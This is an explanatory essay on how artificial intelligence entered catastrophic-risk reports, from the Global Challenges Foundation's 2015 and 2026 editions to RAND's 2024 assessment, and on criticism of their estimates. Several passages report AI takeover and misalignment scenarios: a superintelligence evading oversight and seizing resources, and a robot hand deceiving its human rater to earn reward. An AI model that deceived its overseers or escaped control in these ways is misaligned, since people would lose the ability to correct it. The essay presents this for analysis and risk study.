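# Artificial intelligence in catastrophic-risk reports: how it came to be listed as an extinction hazard, and what critics say

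## What catastrophic-risk reports are and how artificial intelligence joined their lists

A catastrophic-risk report compares several global dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and recommends what to do about them. Foundations, governments, journals and research institutes publish these reports. Since the 2000s many of them have also listed artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their authors think that AI could kill every human being. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have left physical evidence, such as craters and ash, but no AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so AI was added to the lists on the basis of argument and expert judgement.

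A catastrophic-risk report starts with a choice of hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as an asteroid or an AI system. How likely and how bad the harm would be are separate questions. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), funded by Finland's foreign ministry, is a typical case. *Existential Risk* judges risks by their scope (how many people they would affect), severity (how badly) and probability. It covers the leading risks one by one, including AI under its own heading, and then makes recommendations. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped to narrow over 100 proposals to three: rules for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international planning for engineered pandemics, and more political attention to existential risk in general. None of the three is specifically about AI.

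In 2022 members of the U.S. Congress introduced a bill to commission an American assessment of catastrophic risk. It called for expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. Separate estimates are useful because a very unlikely event that kills everyone and a fairly likely one that kills millions can score the same when likelihood is multiplied by consequences, yet they require different preparations.

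The likelihood of an asteroid strike is estimated from observation. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, repeats his figure. The likelihood of a supervolcanic eruption is harder to estimate, though there is a record of past eruptions to study. One as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, may come as often as every 60,000 years or as rarely as every 6 million. The long survival of the genus *Homo* also sets a rough upper limit on the risk from all natural dangers together. From it, one team infers an annual chance of extinction below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

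None of this helps with AI. Past survival is no guide to a technology that did not exist, and there is no base rate, that is, no count of how often such an event has happened before, so estimates rest on judgement. Ord puts the chance of extinction from AI with the wrong aims at one in ten, and says that such figures are meant to give only the right order of magnitude. His estimate is 12,000 times the chance of a large asteroid strike, but it is not based on measurement. According to PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a study comparing AI with solar flares, pandemics and supervolcanoes likewise found AI the hardest of the four to predict and probably the most dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that on such questions researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

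### What counts as catastrophic, and as existential

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms human life or civilisation across the world, whether or not anyone survives. There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that publishes regular reports on these risks, sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, at most about 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

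A survey's findings can sound more alarming than they are when its threshold for catastrophe is low. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The researchers defined a catastrophic outcome as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so an accident could qualify without killing anyone.

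"Existential" has a narrow and a wide sense. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits the term to outcomes that "would result in human extinction". Much academic writing follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and also includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Global Priorities Project uses the wide sense, so its overview of existential risks lists "global totalitarianism", a political order that might leave billions of people alive. Under the American definition, that entry would have to be removed or reclassified as catastrophic rather than existential.

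AI raises the same problem within a single entry. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one of them, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, rather like animals in a zoo. This is an existential catastrophe in the wide sense but not in the narrow sense, since the species survives.

### Four hazards under one name

The entry "artificial intelligence" can refer to at least four different hazards, and they do not share a cause or a remedy.

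The AI scenario that writers most often connect with extinction is the loss of human control over a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument begins with misalignment, in which the makers build a system whose aims differ slightly from the ones they intended. If the system is capable enough, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains, it might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. It might then do something on a huge scale, such as altering the Earth's environment, that kills people, not out of malice but because their survival plays no part in its aims.

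Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered more specific possibilities in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026). The system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to lead people to start a nuclear war. Russell stressed that these fears do not concern current systems. He also thinks that people may be unable to foresee the method, just as chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. He may well be right, but this makes the hazard hard to assess, because report writers cannot check the steps of an unknown mechanism.

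Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to make a weapon. Solving the control problem would not remove this danger, because a system that obeys its users would also obey a terrorist. Russell told the news agency AFP, whose article Geo News republished, that he expects more risk from human misuse than from runaway machines over the next year or two.

AI used in military decision-making could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, even if the AI is not especially capable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes how automated systems could miscalculate or weaken nuclear deterrence, so that a conflict escalates when neither side meant it to. Garcia (2025) considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of this kind in *AI in military decision-making*, the AI entry in the Global Challenges Foundation's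 *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*.

Both of these hazards cause harm through another that is usually on the list already. A group could use AI to design a virus that causes a pandemic, or a faulty warning system could start a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats AI as a capability that changes how other global risks emerge, spread and interact. Anyone ranking AI against pandemics and nuclear war therefore has to decide where to count the resulting deaths, or they will be counted twice. *The Era of Global Risk*, a 2023 handbook of the field, partly separates the risks by giving military AI its own chapter, apart from the one on keeping advanced AI safe.

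The fourth hazard is total surveillance by a state. Governments have long been able to put up cameras, but they lacked the staff to watch every feed. Software can now process thousands of video streams at once and pick out individuals from millions of faces, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. The fear is that a government able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove. People would lose their freedom and humanity perhaps its prospects, which is an existential risk only under the wide definition. Total surveillance can also grow out of efforts to control another hazard. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surveillance needed against people with dangerous AI could spread to other purposes.

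### The all-seeing machine

Popular accounts often merge the runaway superintelligence and the surveillance state into a single machine that sees everything and tries to rule. The villain of the 2023 film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* comes close to this. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* describes it as a "seemingly omnipotent" AI that tries to take over world politics by manipulating digital information. Hagy and Jones (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the film had helped to inspire President Biden's executive order on AI that October, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Bruce Reed, the White House aide who watched the film with Biden, said only that it would have given the president plenty more to worry about if he hadn't already been concerned.

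More sober sources also use the language of omniscience, but they usually describe either total surveillance or a machine with plans of its own, not both. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab uses the phrase "omnipresent and omniscient observation" for surveillance technology. Discover Wildlife's popular list of ways the world could end describes AI as a possible "mastermind" behind other catastrophes but doesn't mention surveillance. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay in Noema, traces the idea of the runaway machine back to fiction such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its computer HAL 9000.

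Tegmark's scenarios, as Conn summarises them, show that superintelligence and totalitarianism are very different risks. In one, an "essentially omniscient" AI uses its powers to make people happy. In another, called "1984", humans run a surveillance state that prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. The Global Priorities Project likewise keeps AI and totalitarianism under separate headings. Anyone who treats them as one problem will look for a single remedy, but engineers might learn to control a superintelligence without ending a police state's surveillance.

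### From speculation to the 2023 Statement

The idea is much older than the reports. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the first mention of self-improving machines causing human extinction to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* of 1863. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea the form that most later writers use. A machine cleverer than its engineers could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in a runaway process known as an "intelligence explosion".

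AI entered the academic study of catastrophe in the early 2000s. Bostrom's 2002 essay on extinction scenarios sorted possible disasters into four groups, including "bangs", or sudden catastrophes. New Space Economy's summary places a misaligned superintelligence in that group, along with asteroid impacts and nuclear holocaust. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century. New research institutes followed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where specialists surveyed in 2008 gave numerical estimates of the dangers. Bostrom restated Good's argument at book length in 2014. A year later a Global Challenges Foundation report included AI among its twelve risks, and Common Dreams (2015) presented it alongside extreme climate change, pandemics and asteroids. In 2007 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had added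 climate change to the threats it considers when setting its symbolic Doomsday Clock, and it later added disruptive technologies.

These lists are not independent. Bostrom wrote the 2002 essay, supplied the usual definition of existential risk, co-wrote the 2008 survey and published the 2014 book. The Global Priorities Project adopted that definition and thanked Ord and ÓhÉigeartaigh for their advice. A fairly small circle of scholars put AI on the agenda, so its appearance on several lists is weaker evidence of the risk than it would be if the lists were independent.

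A much larger group signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The full statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." More than 350 people had signed by the time Popular Science published *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

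The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.

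For so many people to be able to sign it, the sentence had to leave out a great deal. It gives no probability, date or pathway (the steps from hazard to harm, which a reader could examine one at a time), and it does not specify which AI hazard is meant. The Center for AI Safety's press release referred to "advanced, future AI systems", which points to superintelligence, but the signatories signed the sentence, not the press release. They also asked for no particular measure, whereas an open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

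The Statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but it uses the word "extinction" only for AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be a primary cause of human extinction, and nuclear war unlikely to cause it directly.

The United States published its own assessment in 2024, with AI as one of six hazards, and a Lancet Commission took up the subject in 2026. By then there were three main positions in the dispute over listing AI. Some hold that it belongs on the lists as an extinction hazard. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), for example, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Others regard the listing as speculation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion has had no empirical support in sixty years. A third group wants attention on nearer harms.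 Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today".

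## The Global Challenges Foundation reports from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), which included AI and gave probabilities for most of the risks. The report put the chance that AI would end or permanently ruin civilisation within a century at between 0 and 10 per cent, the highest upper bound of any risk on the list. By the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, the foundation's list had only five risks, and its AI entry covered only military decision-making.

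Dennis Pamlin ran the 2015 project for the foundation. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. According to a notice at the front, the opinions are the authors' and may differ from the foundation's.

### How the authors arrived at twelve

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, led a review of the literature. The reviewers compiled 178 relevant books and reports and identified 40 publications that surveyed several dangers. They read the 22 they could obtain, plus ten annual reports by the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one. Climate change came up in 21 of these surveys, nuclear war in 18 and AI in 11. The reviewers defined mentions broadly, so that a passage about the dangers of nuclear weapons in general, for instance, counted as a mention of nuclear war.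 The totals therefore show how often writers raise a subject, not how often they think it could end civilisation.

Next the reviewers looked at the websites of 19 organisations that work on several global dangers. Thirteen covered climate change, thirteen covered nuclear war and five covered AI. A danger then stayed on the list only if some publication described an impact large enough to suggest an irreversible global disaster, and if people could influence either its likelihood or the damage.

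In January 2014, risk researchers reviewed the result at a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, and people from finance reviewed it at another in the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political system, although Pamlin and Armstrong admit that little research could yet confirm how bad it would be.

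The test of human influence excluded a nearby gamma-ray burst, a blast of radiation from space, because nobody could do anything about it. It also excluded the collapse of a "false vacuum", a hypothetical change in the state of the universe that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Supervolcanoes stayed on the list because people can prepare for an eruption even though they can't prevent it. The twelve were therefore chosen as dangers both large enough and worth working on, not as the most likely ways for humanity to end.

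The report sorted the twelve risks into four groups and put AI in the "emerging" group, with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences. It said that these technologies were not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat but probably soon would be. It added that listing them was not an attempt to stop their development.

### What "infinite impact" means

The report defines an infinite impact as either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering, with no recovery. The term is therefore close to "existential risk" in the wide sense, and a probability of infinite impact is not quite the same as a probability of extinction.

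Most of the twelve risks would lead to an infinite impact only indirectly, if at all. The report therefore defines a second level, the infinite impact threshold, at which a disaster is large enough to set off a chain of events leading to collapse and then perhaps to an infinite impact. Experts provisionally suggested setting this threshold at the quick death of two billion people. Elsewhere the report refers to two billion people "negatively affected", a much lower threshold, and does not reconcile the two.

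Pamlin and Armstrong's historical model is LA-602, a paper from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and Robert Oppenheimer had the calculation checked. LA-602 concluded that Teller was wrong but recommended further work. Pamlin and Armstrong consider it the first scientific report on a risk of this class. Like people assessing the risk from AI, the physicists were studying a catastrophe that had never happened. But they knew what a bomb was and which reactions to calculate, while in 2015 nobody could say in any detail what a dangerous AI would consist of.

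The authors wanted a new category mainly because, they argued, ordinary risk studies leave out the extremes. Many analysts ignore outcomes with a probability below 5 per cent, and most climate reports of the time omitted warming beyond five or six degrees from their tables. The World Economic Forum asked people to score the likelihood of each risk over only ten years, and its reports contained little or nothing about AI, asteroids or large volcanoes.

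Economists usually discount future losses, giving them less weight the later they come, so a catastrophe a century away counts for almost nothing. The usual defence is that later generations will be richer and can make up for the loss, but extinction would leave no later generations. Governments also couldn't learn from their mistakes, as they do with floods or financial crises, because no one would survive.

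The authors took the idea partly from Bostrom's existential risks but wanted something officials could use, restricted to dangers people can influence. They found "global catastrophic risk" too vague, since writers apply it to anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation. They did not insist on "infinite" either, and left the final choice of name to others.

### The AI chapter

Armstrong's scenario starts with an AI whose skills are comparable to a person's. Its owners could train it for a profession and copy it at will, so it could replace most human workers and greatly disrupt the economy. Faster computers would improve it at once, and it might soon become extremely intelligent in areas such as research, planning or social skills. If it became good at computer research, it could set off Good's intelligence explosion.

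Armstrong also writes that such a system would be hard for its makers or an international regulator to control. With almost any goal, it would probably try to become more intelligent and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Unless its makers had specified the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, he argues, it would build a world without people, or without anything that makes human life meaningful.

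Armstrong also argues that an AI disaster is more likely to end in extinction than in something less severe, and he calls AI a unique risk for that reason. He reasons that an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also hunt down the survivors, unlike a volcano or a virus. The argument holds only if the AI plans well, waits for its chance and judges that chance correctly. The notes to Armstrong's own diagram of the risk allow for an AI "forced to attack before being ready", which people might contain.

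The scenario could be milder if extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so that no system pulls far ahead of the rest. The world would then contain many AIs of different abilities, and the main dangers would be economic upheaval, wars fought with AI, and other technologies the AIs made possible.

The chapter names five factors that would decide the size of the risk:

- how reliable predictions about AI are
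- whether one AI dominates or many coexist
- how intelligent AIs become
- whether people can control extremely intelligent ones, and how
- whether "whole brain emulations", human minds copied into computers, arrive first

The last of these matters because an emulation would start out with human values, which might remove much of the problem. The first, the reliability of predictions, is an odd choice because it affects what people know about the risk and only indirectly how large it is. Armstrong listed it first, which shows how unsure he was. He calls expert opinion on AI timelines "very unreliable" and says AI could come much sooner or much later than people expected.

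The chapter also discusses competition, drawing on a 2013 paper about AI arms races. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each takes more risk than it would like, for fear that another will finish first. More teams and more hostility between them make the outcome worse. Surprisingly, the teams behave more safely when they don't know how far the others have got.

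Armstrong writes that such a powerful AI, though a threat, could also easily combat most of the other risks on the list. He says whether it is safe depends on how much effort goes into safety as opposed to simply building it.

### The probabilities

The report condensed existing estimates into one "best current estimate" for each level of harm. These estimates cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200.

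| Risk | Chance of reaching the threshold | Chance of infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
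| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate |

The report puts the chance of a nuclear war bad enough to cross the threshold at 1 in 20, but the chance of one with an infinite impact at only 1 in 20,000. These estimates imply that civilisation would eventually recover from all but one in a thousand such wars. The report puts the chance of an infinite impact at about 1 in 770,000 for asteroids and about 1 in 3.3 million for supervolcanoes.

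AI is the only entry with the same figure in both columns. This follows from Armstrong's argument that an AI able to kill two billion people could probably kill everyone. As a result, comparisons between AI and other risks depend heavily on which column is used. At the top of its range, AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to cross the threshold but 2,000 times as likely to have an infinite impact. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that nobody recovers from an AI catastrophe, and the report had no data to check this assumption.

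The figures also differ greatly in quality. The asteroid figures draw on craters, telescope surveys and NASA's published odds for individual objects. For nuclear war, much of the relevant information is secret, such as the list of targets, or psychological, such as how leaders behave under stress. The report calls its supervolcano estimates rudimentary, and the endnote that should list their sources is empty.

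For AI, the endnote cites the 2008 survey from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel on the probability of friendly and unfriendly AI, "including comments to the blog post". Elsewhere, the report says that it relies on peer-reviewed evidence and that peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact for every risk on the list. Its AI figure does not meet that standard, and three of the twelve risks have no such estimate.

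The 2015 report acknowledges how uncertain its assessment of AI is. It calls AI the risk "where least is known" and warns that the only estimates are guesses from a small group, many with "a passion for AI". It also says that nobody could describe the steps from the technology of 2015 to an AI capable of infinite impact, and that data was hard to get because nobody could simulate even a simple version of AI. The point about simulation is now out of date, since researchers can run experiments on capable systems, but those experiments do not by themselves supply the missing steps.

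A range of 0 to 10 per cent is so wide that AI could be by far the most dangerous entry in the table or not belong there at all. The authors included zero deliberately, because they did not think there was general agreement that such an AI is even possible. They explain why the two columns match but not why the range stops at 10 per cent. The range is best read as meaning that the authors could neither rule out a substantial risk nor establish one. Anyone who quotes only the upper figure, or reports the midpoint of 5 per cent, is claiming more than they did.

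The width of the AI range cannot reflect ignorance alone, though. "Unknown consequences" covers dangers that nobody has yet thought of, but the report still gives it exact-looking figures of 5 and 0.1 per cent, citing the same 2008 survey. It could have given a single number for AI or a range for unknown consequences, so which entries look precise is partly a matter of presentation. The separately published executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* calls all these figures "placeholder estimates" and promises to refine them later with better methods, including simulations and structured expert surveys.

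A list of the risks' names leaves out these distinctions. Common Dreams described the report's contents accurately in 2015, but readers could not tell from the names alone that one figure came from astronomy and another from a survey and a blog.

### Why infinity cannot rank the twelve

In the preface László Szombatfalvy, the foundation's founder, defines risk as damage multiplied by probability. This formula cannot rank risks whose damage is infinite, because any probability above zero gives an infinite result, whether it is the supervolcano's 0.00003 per cent or 10 per cent. Halving the chance of nuclear war would therefore not reduce its risk at all. Only a probability of exactly zero would give a different result, and the range for AI starts at zero.

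The same difficulty affects decisions about AI. The report says that no gain can outweigh even a small probability of an infinite loss. Taken literally, this forbids building advanced AI as long as there is any chance that it ends in disaster. But Armstrong also thinks that a safe AI could prevent other infinite losses. Not building it therefore also carries an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no way to decide between the two choices.

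Pamlin and Armstrong saw the problem coming, at least in part. They say that they do not mean "infinite" literally and use the word as a reminder that these risks are of a different kind. For readers who need a finite number, they work one out. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, three quadrillion people are still to come. At 28 million dollars a life, a high valuation that they take from the American judge Richard Posner, they put the loss at 86 sextillion dollars, or 86 followed by 21 zeros. (The multiplication actually gives 84.)

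A finite figure for the loss makes it possible to calculate expected losses again, but they rank the risks in the same order as the probabilities do, because the loss is the same for all twelve. With that figure, the expected loss is about 26 quadrillion dollars for a supervolcano and anywhere from zero to 8.6 sextillion dollars for AI.

In practice the authors treat probability and impact separately. They plot the risks on a scale of probability, with one mark for the threshold and another for infinite impact, and never publish a combined ranking. An endnote quotes a 1981 paper by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who objected to multiplying the two and preferred to define risk as "probability and consequence". Their definition suits a report of this kind better than the one in the preface, which it contradicts.

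*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* also suggests borrowing a method from industrial safety. Planners sometimes plot the number of deaths an accident could cause against how often it might happen, and a few set a death toll above which they accept no probability. A worldwide limit like this would encourage engineers to build systems that cannot do more than a certain amount of damage. The limit avoids the infinite product, but for AI someone would still have to show that a given system could not exceed it, and in 2015 nobody knew how to do that.

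"Infinite impact" is therefore useful only for deciding which dangers belong in the category. Their ranking depends entirely on their probabilities, and the probability for AI is the least certain number in the table.

### From superintelligence to military decisions

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five dangers: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Pandemics, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology and nanotechnology no longer have their own entries.

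The standard for inclusion is also different. The Global Challenges Foundation now defines a global catastrophic risk as something that can threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. An event can meet that definition even if civilisation recovers within a generation. AI could therefore qualify by making a large war more likely, even without an intelligence explosion or evidence that humanity might die out.

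The foundation also changed how it assigns the writing. Armstrong, whose field was the long-term future of AI, wrote the 2015 chapter on all twelve risks. Orback (2026) explains in *Forward* that each risk in the 2026 edition gets a short overview of its background and existing rules, followed by a specialist's article. Garcia's specialist article on AI, with its concern about nuclear command, is about what states do with AI, whereas Armstrong wrote about what an AI might do on its own.

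Military AI had a minor role in the 2015 report. Armstrong placed war fought with AI in the milder branch of his scenario, in which superintelligence never arrives, and thought that military researchers might build in more safeguards than others. In the 2026 edition, the military is the source of the danger. Teams in the 2013 model raced to build the first powerful AI, whereas Orback, a strategic adviser to the foundation, describes an arms race for autonomous weapons that is already under way. He wants a legally binding agreement to govern them but concedes that it will be hard to get.

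The narrower 2026 claim is easier to check because observers can follow armies, weapons programmes and treaty talks, while Armstrong's scenario depended on a kind of machine that nobody had built. But Orback does not say in the foreword whether the foundation still takes the figure of 0 to 10 per cent seriously.

Orback gives no reason for limiting the entry to military uses, but the foundation's own interests may plausibly explain it. In the executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), the foundation already described its main concerns as climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, and its aim as stronger international decision-making. Military AI fits that programme well, because governments can negotiate over weapons in a way that they cannot yet negotiate over a hypothetical superintelligence. If so, the foundation was returning to its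 usual subjects after an unusually wide survey written with Oxford researchers, and the change is not evidence that it had re-examined Armstrong's scenario and rejected it.

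## The United States assessment of 2024 and the Lancet Commission of 2026

Congress set most of the subjects of the first official American assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation had chosen its own. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of threats to human health this century. Both lists include AI, but RAND's researchers gave no probability of their own for it, and the Lancet Commission included only its malicious use.

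### How the Act made room for AI

The Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, does not mention AI by name. The examples of threats in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The same words appeared in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill that Senator Rob Portman and three colleagues introduced that June. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, so the phrase was not a response to excitement over chatbots.

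Homeland Security and RAND chose which emerging technologies to assess. In a footnote to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) explain that they concentrated on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. They covered synthetic biology in their chapter on pandemics, so AI was the only emerging technology with its own entry. The statute leaves the choice of technologies open, although Pielke, who welcomed the assessment, wrote that Congress had asked for a focus on AI.

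Congress also loosened the criteria for inclusion between the Senate bill and the final law. Under the bill, a threat had to be capable of seriously harming or destroying civilisation "at the global scale", or of causing extinction. Under the law, a threat qualifies if it could lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, that would cover a cyberattack that ruined a country's power grids. AI can therefore belong on the American list without being an extinction hazard.

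The Act kept the bill's 30-year period. For individual threats, the U.S. Code requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences only "where reasonably feasible and credible", an exception that proved important for AI. Homeland Security must also list very unlikely threats, explain the risks in lay terms and forecast whether they will rise or fall over the next ten years.

The first report was due by December 2023 but came out about ten months late. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it as new on 31 October. The next is due in 2033. Pielke would prefer an update every year or two. AI is a strong argument for his view, because a description of the technology from 2024 will be of little use in 2033.

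Much of the Act concerns survival after a disaster. Homeland Security must prepare a strategy for supplying food, water, shelter and other basics that assumes infrastructure is destroyed, local governments barely function and the armed forces can give little help. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, must then test the strategy in an exercise.

### Why RAND did not rank the hazards by probability

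Willis and colleagues worked at a federally funded centre that RAND runs for Homeland Security. They searched research databases and reviewed published, unclassified work on the six hazards. They did not survey experts or build their own models.

Willis and colleagues also decided not to make probabilities their main result, mainly because the evidence was too thin. Supereruptions are rare and happened in the distant past, and an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for probability judgements in a structured way, can help when data are lacking, but the team thought it would probably not be enough for risks as new or as poorly understood as these.

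They also doubted that a common scale would help anyone. An asteroid follows an orbit, a pandemic depends on travel and medicine, and the danger from AI comes from people pursuing a technology they expect to be useful. They wrote that comparing such different processes mainly by a number would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

They asked the same questions about each hazard: what causes it, what it could do, how good the evidence is and where people could intervene. This lets readers see which steps in a chain of events researchers understand and which they do not.

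They took a broad view of catastrophe, considering deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capability, which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. A danger could count if it killed few people but brought society to a halt. It could also count if it developed slowly, as in their example of AI gradually spreading through critical infrastructure. AI could qualify far more easily under this definition than under the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report, which required a possible end to civilisation.

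For the six hazards, Willis and colleagues give the following likelihoods and ten-year trends.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | "deeply uncertain", no figure | increasing |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | once in about 10 million years | constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | from negligible to over 80% this century | increasing |
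| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | increasing |
| Severe pandemic | no single figure | increasing |
| Supervolcano | once in about 15,000 years | constant |

The rates for the two natural hazards convert to about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and 1 in 330,000 for the large asteroid or comet over the Act's 30 years. The range for nuclear war is drawn from other people's estimates and is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. There is no numerical estimate for AI.

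### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

Willis and colleagues consider AI different in kind from the other five hazards because it has no physical force of its own. An asteroid or a virus harms people directly, but AI does harm only through something else. They compare it to petrol on a fire. Someone might use AI to deliberately cause a catastrophe, or an AI system with influence over something important might act in ways its makers did not intend.

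Unintended harm often begins with a badly specified goal. Engineers train a system to maximise a score that only approximates what they want. In a 2017 experiment that the assessment describes, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a human observer judged its success. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the observer rewarded it. The same mistake would be far more serious in a system that ran a power grid.

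Other failures can make this one worse. A system may behave well in training and badly in conditions that its training didn't cover, and an attacker can corrupt its training data or cause errors with altered inputs. Engineers may not notice an error, because they often can't tell how a system reached its answer. Retraining may not fix a fault either. Willis and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a system to be honest can make it better at deception.

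The assessment then describes how these failures could lead to particular catastrophes. It rates an AI setting off a weapon nobody meant to use as the least likely route to nuclear war. It considers a false alarm much more likely, in which software wrongly reports an incoming attack and a leader orders retaliation. A government might also strike first because it trusted AI and sensors to find all of its enemy's missiles. Even AI kept separate from nuclear weapons could add to the danger, for instance by making military deception easier and so destroying trust between rivals.

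The main evidence on pandemics is indirect. In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring in drug-discovery software to favour toxic molecules, and it generated new candidates for chemical weapons. This supports the claim about pandemics only by analogy, because a nerve agent does not spread from person to person. Willis and colleagues also point out that an attacker would still have to make the substance, which takes skill and equipment as well as information.

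AI could damage the environment if, say, a farming system maximised crops without valuing forests. The authors judge that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are without it, "which seems high as it is". As an economic example, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in a day in 2012 because of faulty software. They think whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the financial system was than on any remarkable ability of the AI.

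### Disempowerment, and the missing evidence

Human disempowerment is the only pathway in the chapter where AI itself would be the main danger. It closely resembles Armstrong's 2015 scenario, in which an AI far more capable than people takes power and resources to pursue its own goals.

Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of people losing control of AI over a century "unknowable" and find no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. They add that even if it did happen, nobody has shown what the AI would do to cause a global catastrophe. Until someone does, they regard such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". RAND researchers took up the question of how AI could cause such a catastrophe in a separate study in 2025.

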